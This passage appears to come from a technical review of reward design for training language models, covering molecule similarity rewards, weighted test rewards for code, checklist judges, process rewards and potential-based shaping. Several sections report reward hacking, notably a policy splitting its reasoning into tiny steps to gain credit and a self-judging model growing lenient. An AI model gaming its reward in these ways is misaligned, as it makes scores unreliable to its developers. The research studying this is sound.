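reward = 0.1 × valid + 0.5 × similarity × valid + 0.4 × exact

where "valid" is 1 if the string describes a chemically possible molecule and "exact" is 1 if it describes the right one. They trained three models with the same architecture, data and settings, and changed only the similarity term. One used edit similarity and one used Tanimoto similarity. The third used a neural network that compares drawings of the two molecules.

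The model was trained with minimum risk training, a method related to GRPO. For each picture, the model samples 32 candidates, and the update reduces their average shortfall from a perfect reward, giving more weight to candidates with higher probability under the model. The method doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so a tiny difference in similarity has only a tiny effect.

| Percentage of exactly correct answers | Without reward training | Edit | Tanimoto | Visual |
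|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPO, Japanese patents | 71.0 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| ACS, journal articles | 75.8 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| WildMol-10K, varied documents | 66.6 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 76.9 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 87.4 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

The choice of measure made little difference. The three models were within two percentage points of each other on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, ACS, the gap was 3.6 points, but that is only 12 of its 331 pictures. Lyu and Ke trained each model once and sensibly do not rank the measures.

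The ordering was slightly clearer in a second test, where Lyu and Ke applied the three rewards to SwinOCSR, an older and much weaker model. Tanimoto similarity did best on eight of the ten benchmarks, and the visual score did worst on all ten, but edit and Tanimoto similarity stayed within 2.4 points of each other. All three rewards improved the model greatly. On one patent benchmark, for example, accuracy rose from 26.9% to between 70% and 73%.

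These results compare similarity terms with each other, and no run used only the validity and exact-match terms. COMO's starting model already read most pictures correctly, so the exact-match term alone would often have distinguished good candidates from bad ones. The large gains over ordinary training therefore don't show that partial credit helped.

Even the size of those gains is uncertain. Lyu and Ke attribute them to the training method, because adding the same 83,000 molecules to ordinary training barely changed accuracy. But ordinary training needs the position of every atom in the picture, so that run used clean computer drawings, while the reward-trained models were trained on the real pictures. Some of the improvement on real documents may come from training on real pictures.

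A similarity reward can also fail to help. The developers of MolSight, another picture-reading system, trained it using GRPO with a reward that combined Tanimoto similarity and a score for three-dimensional arrangement. Lyu and Ke report that the share of exactly correct answers on a benchmark of US patents fell from 91.2% for the version released before this stage to 90.3% for the one released after it.

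### Rewards that combine several measures

A developer who doesn't trust any one measure can combine several. *Logos* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of measures to reward models that read a description of a molecule and write its structure.

| Component | Weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.2 | The right molecule |
| Smooth exact match | 0.2 | A small edit distance between the two molecules' InChI strings |
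| Fingerprint similarity | 0.1 | Tanimoto similarity, using three kinds of fingerprint |
| Format | 0.1 | An answer that a program can read |
| Reasoning | 0.1 | A written explanation above a minimum length |
| Length | 0.1 | An explanation that does not run on |
| Anti-copying | 0.1 | An original answer, with few references to the examples in the prompt |

InChI is another way of writing molecules as text. It has one standard string for each structure, so the same molecule can't appear as both CCO and OCC. But every standard InChI string begins with the same few characters, so a comparison of two unrelated small molecules can give some credit for the shared opening unless the software removes it.

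Some prompts include example descriptions with their molecules, so the reward has an anti-copying component that gives 0 if the model's answer is one of those molecules. This component has a weight of 0.1, and Wen and colleagues do not describe a zero here as cancelling the rest of the reward. A copied molecule that resembles the target could still receive most of the credit for similarity, format and reasoning. Multiplying the whole reward by the anti-copying score would have given copied answers a total reward of 0.

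On ChEBI-20, a benchmark of biochemical descriptions, the 4-billion-parameter version of Logos gave exactly the right molecule 55.9% of the time and the 1.5-billion-parameter version 34.1%, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025. Nearly all of the smaller version's answers were chemically valid, compared with 78% of GPT-5's. Wen and colleagues tested removing whole stages of training but not individual parts of the reward, so these results do not show what the similarity terms contributed.

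A system that handles many kinds of scientific data can instead choose a measure for each type of answer. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (Sage S2.1 Flash Team, 2026) describes such a scheme for a 320-billion-parameter model that takes in molecules, biological sequences and measured spectra.

| Type of answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| A category | Whether the label is correct |
| A set, or sites within a molecule or sequence | Overlap with the true set |
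| A number | A fixed error scale or tolerance |
| A new or edited molecule | Chemical equivalence, structural similarity and the constraints of the task, with partial credit on some tasks |

Overlap suits questions such as which parts of a protein bind to another molecule. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids and ten of them form the binding site. A model that names nine of the ten and nothing else has an F1 score of 0.95. Naming all 200 would find the whole site but score only 0.10, because F1 also penalizes false alarms. An error scale would be a poor choice here, even though the positions are numbers. It would give position 41 nearly full credit when the answer is 40, while a plain overlap score would give it none.

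The Sage team used GRPO to train only the components that convert scientific data into a form the language model can read, and left the language model unchanged. Some training questions have answers from laboratory annotations. Others ask about a scientific model's predictions, which are supplied as input. For the second kind, the reward measures how well the language model uses those predictions, as the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* notes, so an answer can get a perfect score and still make a false statement about biology.

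The technical report gives no formulas for these rewards and does not compare them with each other. Its main evaluation covers 33 benchmarks in areas such as coding, office work and web search, so those scores are not evidence of how well the grading of molecules works either.

### Grading a synthesis by predicting its product

Retrosynthesis is the task of working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that could produce it. Most targets have several workable recipes, but a dataset usually records only the one in a particular patent. Exact-match grading marks all the others wrong, and grading by similarity to the recorded ingredients is little better, because a good alternative may use quite different chemistry.

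In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded proposed ingredients by using the Molecular Transformer to predict their main product and checking whether it was the target. The reward also depended on whether the ingredients matched the recorded ones.

| Ingredients match the record? | Predicted product is the target? | Reward |
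|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | −1 |

An unreadable answer also gets −1. The 0.8 reward protects the policy from some of the predictor's mistakes. If chemists have carried out a reaction and the predictor predicts a different product, the predictor is probably wrong, so the policy still gets most of the credit. The policy doesn't have this protection when its recipe is unrecorded.

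This training raised the share of first-choice answers predicted to produce the target from 83.1% to 90.1%. Exact matches with the recorded ingredients rose only from 57.5% to 57.9%. Other reward settings had less desirable effects.

| Reward for: both matches / record only / product only / neither | Matches the record | Predicted product is the target |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 83.1% |
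| 1 / 0.8 / 0.2 / −1 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| 1 / 1 / 0 / −1 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 / 1 / 1 / −1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

The third row is surprising because that setting gave full reward for matching the record regardless of the predictor's output, yet it produced the fewest matches and the most agreement with the predictor. Lan and colleagues do not propose a mechanism for this. The result suggests that a developer cannot predict the effect of a composite reward from its weights and has to run the experiment.

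The gain in predicted products is also hard to interpret, because the same copy of the Molecular Transformer supplied both the training reward and the test score. A policy could improve on both by learning which ingredients exploit the predictor's errors. ether0's synthesis task also relies on the Molecular Transformer, which scored 64.1% on ether0's reaction test. That score gives some idea of how often the predictor can be wrong, although the synthesis task involves a different kind of reaction.

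Suppose 60% of a policy's proposed recipes would work, and the predictor accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The verifier then rewards 62% of the proposals, and about one in eight of the rewarded recipes would fail in the laboratory. Training makes the policy more likely to propose the accepted recipes, including the bad ones, and less likely to propose workable recipes that the predictor wrongly rejects.

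As a check that did not depend on the predictor, Lan and colleagues had organic chemists rank anonymous sets of ingredients for 131 randomly chosen targets by how feasible they looked. The chemists preferred the trained model's proposal to the recorded one in 71.8% of cases, and to that of a rival model, EditRetro, in 67.9%. EditRetro matches the record more often than the trained model does, so this is good evidence that agreement with the record is a poor measure of quality. But the chemists did not see proposals from the model before reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from their rankings how much the predictor's feedback improved it. Nobody ran the reactions, and the reward does not account for cost, yield or reaction conditions.

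### Biological models as approximate verifiers

Predictions in biology often have no recorded answer. A typical question is whether switching off one gene in a certain kind of cell changes the activity of another. There are far too many combinations of genes and cells to test them all in a laboratory. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on such questions, using rewards from other models that had learned from biological data. They call this approach soft verification.

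If a biological model gives a probability of 0.8 that the second gene's activity will change, a soft reward can give 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The average reward is highest when the policy always answers "yes", so the policy doesn't learn the biological model's uncertainty. GRPO pushes the policy toward always answering "yes" even faster, because it magnifies small gaps between scores. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49, which mean the biological model is very uncertain, push the policy almost as hard as scores of 0.99 and 0.01.

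The policy also inherits the biological model's systematic errors. If that model was trained mostly on one kind of cell and wrongly predicts that other kinds behave the same way, the policy learns to make the same error. Adding a second biological model helps only where its errors differ from those of the first.

Istrate and colleagues reported leading results on PerturbQA, a benchmark built from laboratory experiments in which researchers switched genes off. This is a stronger test than scoring the policy with the biological model that served as its verifier, because learning that model's mistakes would lower the policy's score on PerturbQA.

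### How wrong a similar answer can be

The Logos results show that wrong molecules can still get high similarity scores. The smaller model's answers on ChEBI-20 had an average similarity of 0.94 to the right molecules on the MACCS fingerprint, which checks for a fixed list of common structural patterns. Two-thirds of those answers were wrong. Since exact matches score 1, the wrong answers must have averaged about 0.91. On the Morgan fingerprint, which records the surroundings of each atom, the same wrong answers averaged about 0.61. A threshold of 0.7 could therefore pass most of the wrong answers with MACCS but fail most of them with Morgan.

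COMO's wrong answers were also close to correct, with an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.82 on Staker, its largest benchmark. A valid answer with that similarity earns 0.51 under COMO's reward, about half as much as the right molecule. In one such error, the model read an azide, a reactive group of three nitrogen atoms with internal charges, as an uncharged chain of three nitrogens, which looks similar when drawn but has different chemistry.

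Similarity scores can also make errors in training labels less harmful. Lyu and Ke found benchmark labels that contradicted the pictures, including one that gave an acid where the drawing clearly showed its methyl ester. A correct reading of that picture would get no credit from an exact comparison but some from a similarity score.

Structural similarity is an even weaker guide to what a molecule does. To write ether0's multiple-choice questions, Narayanan and colleagues used Tanimoto similarity to find wrong options that resembled the right one but differed in a measured property such as toxicity or smell. A reward based on similarity would have given those wrong options a high score.

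Similarity is therefore useful for ranking failed attempts at a known structure, but it can't show that an attempt succeeded. A reward that uses it should score the exact molecule clearly higher than any near miss, as COMO's does. It is unclear whether ranking the failures speeds up learning, because neither COMO nor Logos repeated its training without the similarity terms.

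## How is credit divided among the requirements and steps of an answer?

Similarity scores grade an answer as a whole, but many answers have to meet several separate requirements. The simplest partial credit for these answers is the fraction of requirements they meet. For example, a verifier can give 0.2 for each of five requirements met.

For computer programs, the requirements are usually tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. This treats every test as equally informative, even though some are much easier than others and many overlap. If fifty tests exercise the same few lines of a program, getting those lines right earns credit for all fifty. A program can therefore receive most of the reward without any progress on the hard part of the problem.

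### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how lopsided test suites are, counting a test as easy if more than 80% of a model's programs passed it. Before any reinforcement learning, over 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming exercises. Training made more of the tests easy.

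GRPO compares each attempt with the group average, so a large number of easy tests can outweigh a hard one. Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests, each of which 95% of attempts pass, and one hard test that 20% pass. The average attempt passes 95.2 tests. An attempt that passes the hard test and 90 easy ones passes only 91, so training makes it less likely. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

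Giving hard tests more weight isn't enough to fix it. Their method, VeRPO, also divides by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

weight of a test = exp(−2ρ) / (number of tests with a similar pass rate)

Here ρ is the share of attempts that pass the test. The numerator is 0.15 for the easy tests and 0.67 for the hard one. The denominator is a smoothed count, about 100 for the easy tests and 1 for the hard one, so the easy tests now have a combined weight of 0.15.

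| Reward | Group average | Attempt with the hard test and 90 easy ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.943 | 0.901 | −0.042 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 14.34 | 14.13 | −0.21 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number (VeRPO) | 0.28 | 0.81 | +0.53 |

VeRPO's count groups tests by how many attempts pass them, regardless of what they check. Two hard tests with similar pass rates share their weight even if they check unrelated features, and tests of the same feature don't share weight if their pass rates differ. VeRPO therefore corrects for the number of easy tests, but only indirectly for tests that check the same feature.

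VeRPO adds a binary reward for passing all the tests, which keeps the full solution as the goal. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with up to four tries per problem, showing it the test results after each failed try. The table gives success rates on three of their harder benchmarks.

| Training reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 43.3% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
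| Share of tests passed | 43.5% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 44.3% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's binary part + share of tests passed | 44.3% | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Full VeRPO | 45.7% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Used alone, the share of tests passed did worse than a binary reward on two of these benchmarks. Adding it to a binary reward helped slightly, and adding the weighted version helped more. Full VeRPO scored 8.8 points above standard GRPO on Codeforces, but this overstates the value of partial credit. VeRPO's binary part alone scored 3.1 points above standard GRPO, from which it differs in at least one way, because its reward shrinks by 5% with each try. The weighted tests added the other 5.8 points. When the model had only one try per problem, VeRPO's average lead over binary rewards was just 1.3 points.

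### Checklists that a language model judges

If a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris, a program can count the bullet points but can't reliably judge whether they are about Paris. To score requirements that a program can't reliably check, *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used two language models. The first turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. The second, the judge, answered each question about the response, and the reward was the share of yes answers. Expert rubrics for open-ended science apply the same idea to criteria that are much harder to judge.

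The experiment trained Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on prompts whose constraints a program could also check. Training didn't use that program, so it could serve as an independent test. The alternative to a checklist was a single verdict from the same judge on the whole response. These are scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, where the model scored 73.9% before training:

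| Judge | Single verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped with the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one. Using the checking program itself as the reward gave 88.9%.

A weaker judge might benefit from judging requirements separately because the score then averages several noisy judgments. When the 20-billion-parameter judge gave a single verdict on the whole response, it accepted 47.7% of correct responses and rejected 66.2% of incorrect ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87.3% of the requirements that were met and rejected 71.7% of those that weren't. The next table shows what these rates imply for a prompt with five requirements, assuming the judge's errors on different items are independent.

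| Requirements met | Checklist: average score | Checklist: standard deviation | Single verdict: average score | Single verdict: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Both methods separate a complete response from a near miss by a similar amount, 0.12 for the checklist and 0.14 for the single verdict. But the checklist's scores vary only a third as much by chance, so the better response is more likely to get the higher score. The checklist's drawback is that a near miss gets most of the credit. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a more accurate update when the reduction in noise outweighs this undeserved credit. Errors on different items are probably somewhat correlated, which would make the real benefit smaller than in the table.

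Some of the verdicts counted as the judge's errors are also not mistakes. In one example, a prompt asks for two science fiction books, and the response lists *1984* and *Brave New World*. The checking program accepts the response because it checks only the number of items and the closing phrase, while a judge may reject it because the books are political fiction. That may be why the larger judge's single verdicts trained the model well even though they often disagreed with the program.

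The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the judge. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the score was 75.1% with checklists from the untrained Command R7B and 82.4% with checklists from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, switching to the larger judge added only 1.6 points.

### When a model grades itself

Dash and colleagues also made the model its own judge, which avoids running a second model. The model can then raise its reward either by writing better responses or by outputting "yes" more often when it judges them. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, because the model writes and judges with the same parameters. Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps as the judge became too lenient.

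Their remedy has three parts:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces the noise in its verdicts.
- It trains as a judge alongside its training as a writer, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses. Those responses count as examples only when its repeated verdicts largely agree.
- A penalty discourages yes verdicts on items with mixed votes, if the response failed the checklist as a whole.

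With all three parts of the remedy and eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps, which is better than the starting point but well below what an outside judge achieved. The remedy depends on labelled examples, so the model isn't learning entirely from its own judgments. Grading with a frozen copy of the original model avoided the collapse but produced no improvement, leaving the score at 73.8%.

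### Adding rewards on different scales

A checklist puts every requirement on the same scale, but other rewards mix scales. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the format of the output and between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the calls. The usual practice is to add such rewards and compute GRPO's advantages from the totals. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately with GRPO's advantage formula, then adds the results and rescales the totals.

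| Attempt | Format | Correctness | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, right calls | 1 | 3 | +1.15 | +1.41 |
| Wrong format, right calls | 0 | 3 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Right format, wrong calls | 1 | −3 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong format, wrong calls | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −1.41 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalized, correctness counts six times as much as format, only because its scores are six times as far apart. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies the general problem that the reward with the larger variance dominates the advantage. Normalizing each reward first gives both equal influence here, whatever their original units.

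If the developer deliberately gave correctness a wide scale, normalizing the rewards to have equal influence erases that choice. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of trajectory planning, similarly argues that GRPO's own division by the standard deviation can distort training when reward scales encode priorities. A developer who normalizes first should therefore set priorities with explicit weights afterwards.

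Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a model often optimizes the easiest reward regardless of how the rewards are weighted. They therefore gate the easy reward, giving it only once the harder one reaches a threshold.

They also argue that adding the rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose there are two attempts and two requirements, and one attempt meets neither requirement. Adding first gives the other attempt an advantage of +1 whether it meets one or both. Normalizing first gives it +1 for meeting one and +2 for meeting both, before the final rescaling. But normalizing first can't separate every combination. They expect it to preserve the difference in a group of three where two attempts meet only the first requirement and one meets only the second. With equal weights, however, the two normalized rewards cancel, and every attempt gets 0.

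In five training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both format and correctness. Results elsewhere are mixed. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on predicting a product's weight, dimensions and foldability from pictures and text. GDPO had a relative error of 26.2% for weight, compared with 30.9% for GRPO, but did slightly worse on foldability. On a second task, estimating the nutrients in a meal, GDPO had a higher average error, 38.7% compared with 35.0%.

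Both methods still give every word of an answer the same advantage. If a model gets the weight and dimensions wrong but the foldability right, the total may be below average, and training then discourages the correct prediction along with the reasoning behind it. Li and colleagues gave each part of the answer its own advantage. They used the model's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on earlier ones, to match sentences of the reasoning to parts of the answer.

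Applying the separate advantages only to the predicted values left the error for weight almost unchanged, at 30.8%, while applying them only to the reasoning cut it to 25.3%. The full method's gain was smaller when averaged over three training runs, with the error falling from 28.4% to 26.1%. Still, the comparison suggests that it matters which parts of the reasoning receive the credit.

### The case for scoring reasoning steps

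An outcome reward has the same problem with a long calculation. If the first nine steps are right and the tenth is wrong, training discourages all ten. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the first error came after 34% of the steps.

To test whether these correct beginnings were useful, they had a model try each of the 30 questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 32 times. On eight of the questions where all 32 attempts failed, continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt led to at least one right answer. This is limited evidence that the beginnings helped, because the model made 32 continuations from each one, or up to 1,024 extra tries per question, and that many fresh attempts might also have solved some of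 those questions.

In training, another language model, called a process reward model, usually judges the steps. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) object in *VeriGate* that its scores are themselves a proxy. They found that the scores matched the correctness of the final answer reasonably well on MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark, but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. When they trained a policy to maximize the combined step scores, those scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

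Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every attempt in a group fails, which happens often. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on any attempt for 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. They report gains in average accuracy of about 20% for that model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

A weakness of this design is that groups in which every attempt fails come mostly from hard problems, where the scorer is least reliable. VeriGate compares step scores within a group, so a trick that inflates all of them equally gains no reward, but one that works on only some of the attempts still would.

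### VPPO: credit up to the first mistake

Liu, Yu and colleagues ask less of the scorer. Their method, VPPO, uses it only to find the first wrong step, a task that benchmarks can test because it has a definite answer. It works as follows:

1. The policy numbers its steps as it writes.
2. A process reward model scores each step. In a failed attempt, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error.
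3. Every word of a correct attempt gets a value of 1. In a failed attempt, words before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0.
4. VPPO averages the values within each attempt, then across the group, and subtracts the group average from each word's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group has four attempts, and each failed attempt is correct for exactly its first half.

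| Part of the attempt | One success: outcome reward | One success: VPPO | No success: outcome reward | No success: VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | +0.75 | +0.56 | – | – |
| Failed attempt, before the error | −0.25 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Failed attempt, from the error on | −0.25 | −0.44 | 0 | −0.25 |

VPPO encourages correct beginnings and discourages what follows them, even when every attempt fails. If two attempts in the group succeeded, however, the average would rise to 0.63 and the correct beginnings would get a value of −0.13. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore replaced negative values on correct beginnings with 0 for models already trained to follow instructions.

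They also analysed a simplified problem in which reasoning is a tree with *H* levels and few correct paths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning from outcomes needs at least about 2^*H*/*H* samples, while learning from correct beginnings needs at most about *H*. For 20 levels, that is roughly 50,000 samples compared with 20. The difference was far smaller on real problems, as these averages over eight mathematics benchmarks show.

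| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Outcome mixed with the average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Failed attempts scored by their share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Mixing in the average step score did worse than ignoring the steps. Scoring whole attempts by their share of correct steps slightly helped only one of the three models. VPPO improved all three by 1.4 to 1.9 points.

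Even this limited use of the scorer led to reward hacking. The first version of VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, and the policy learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. An error then fell in a small step instead of a large one, which left more text to reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding credit from the last stretch before the error. They made that stretch as long as the question because this worked best in their tests, not for a theoretical reason.

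### Scoring steps in scientific problems

Scientific reasoning often involves searching the literature or running specialised software, which makes its steps harder to judge. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer for such steps on about 16,600 worked attempts at problems in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. A step counted as good if any software it used ran properly and enough continuations from it reached the known answer. Because the labels depend partly on final answers, a flawed step that usually leads to the right answer could pass.

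They then used the scorer to train Qwen3-VL-8B and compared the scorer with a general-purpose one and with a learned model that scored only final results.

| Training reward | BioProBench (laboratory procedures) | ChemBench (chemistry) | Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 60.1 | 37.5 |
| General-purpose scorer | 66.3 | 63.0 | 39.5 |
| Learned outcome model | 68.7 | 65.2 | 40.2 |
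| Sci-PRM | 69.6 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

The gains over outcome scoring range from 0.9 to 14.4 points. The general-purpose scorer, by contrast, did worse than outcome scoring on all three benchmarks. Since the outcome model was a learned judge, we can't tell from these results how Sci-PRM would compare with an exact check of the answer.

Sci-PRM also makes errors. In a separate test, it had an F1 score of 0.83 on steps that didn't use software or searches but only 0.56 on steps that did, where random guessing scored 0.35. The reason to accept these errors is that Sci-PRM is faster than running the software, which took 283 seconds on average for one type of molecular problem, compared with less than one second for Sci-PRM.

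### Do outcome rewards already favour correct reasoning?

Process rewards also helped a very small model with mathematics. One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 63.73% with process rewards alone and 53.75% with outcome rewards alone. The model trained with process rewards also produced more valid steps. Mixtures generally did better the more weight they gave to process rewards, but a mixture with only 10% process reward did worse than outcome rewards alone.

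Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards already push a model towards correct reasoning, without anyone scoring the steps. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is then μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

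correct reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −*p*(α − β) / σ

When α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. For example, with *p* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, they are about +1.0 and −0.43. Training should therefore make correct reasoning more common.

The proof assumes that correct reasoning is more likely to give the right answer, and that each group of answers is large and contains both right and wrong ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can fail when a model has learned a bias that happens to give the right answers.

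The result also holds only on average across all flawed reasoning. In the example, μ is 0.41, so a particular shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time would get a positive advantage, and training would reinforce it. A third of the attempts with right answers would have flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is right, every attempt has an advantage of zero, so GRPO does nothing to reduce the remaining flaws.

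Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with outcome rewards. Given enough tries, the original model catches up with the trained one in the share of problems it solves at least once. Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if some attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 even with 1,024 tries, but it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

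In a replication of the training, correct reasoning became more common from the first training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Why the findings differ

These results are compatible because Wen and colleagues compared models trained on outcome rewards with models that had no reinforcement learning, while the other experiments compared outcome rewards with process rewards. Outcome rewards can improve reasoning, and a good step scorer can still improve it further.

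The gain from process rewards seems to depend on the size of the model. Process rewards added 10 points at half a billion parameters, but VPPO added less than 2 at 4 to 8 billion. A weak model often reasons correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, which lowers α and narrows its gap with β. Outcome rewards are then a weaker signal of whether the reasoning was correct. The problems also differed, so size may not fully explain the difference in gains.

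Whether process rewards help can depend on the quality of the scorer and on how its step scores are used. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, Sci-PRM beat outcome scoring on every benchmark, while the general-purpose scorer did worse than outcome scoring on all of them. In the VPPO experiments, using the step scores to find the first error produced a gain, but averaging them produced a loss.

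The results also depend on what was measured. VPPO and Sci-PRM improved final answers, while Wen and colleagues' main result is about reasoning, as judged by another model. In the GSM8K experiment and VeriGate, process rewards improved both answers and reasoning, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model had no counterpart trained with process rewards.

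## When does partial credit help a model learn, and when does it hold it back?

Partial credit for tests, checklist items and reasoning steps worked better than a binary reward in some experiments and worse in others. It can change which behaviour earns the highest average reward and how quickly training finds that behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats these two effects separately and notes that theory explains the first much more fully than the second.

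### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A badly chosen intermediate reward can lead a model away from its goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, illustrates the problem with a small calculation. Suppose each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point in total, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting another 3 points for each step back removes this gain, because the two steps then lose 2 points in total, as they would without the bonus.

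Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this fix into a theorem. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can measure how close the state is to the goal. For each move from *s* to *s*′, add the reward

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that this addition does not change which policies have the highest average reward, whatever potential the developer chooses. The proof has three steps.

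1. Add up the extra rewards along an attempt. For three steps through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, they are (γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)). Every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀). The same cancellation works for any number of steps.
2. Remove the term for the final state by setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt can end. If attempts never end, this term shrinks to nothing by itself, provided that γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded.
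3. Only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. It depends on where the attempt started and not on anything the policy did, so it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other reward for moving between states is safe in every environment. A developer who wants to use such a reward needs to know more about the task.

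A good potential can make learning much faster. In one test, a program had to cross a grid in which each move went the intended way about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the number of moves left. The ideal potential for each state would equal the highest total reward still obtainable from it, but finding those values would mean solving the problem itself.

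The theorem is less useful for GRPO, which usually compares the total scores of whole attempts. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 shaping adds the same total, −Φ(*s*₀), to each score, and subtracting the group's average removes it. A group of eight failures would still have eight equal scores. Potential-based shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

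### Why a final partial score is different

Suppose a task has five requirements and the potential is 0.2 for each one met so far. A model that meets three of them and stops earns 0.6. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end, so the verifier would have to subtract the 0.6. With partial credit, the model keeps it. GRPO can then learn from the difference in reward between attempts, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

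The two rewards can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Average partial credit | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always meets three of the five requirements | 0.6 | 0 |
| Meets all five half the time and none otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

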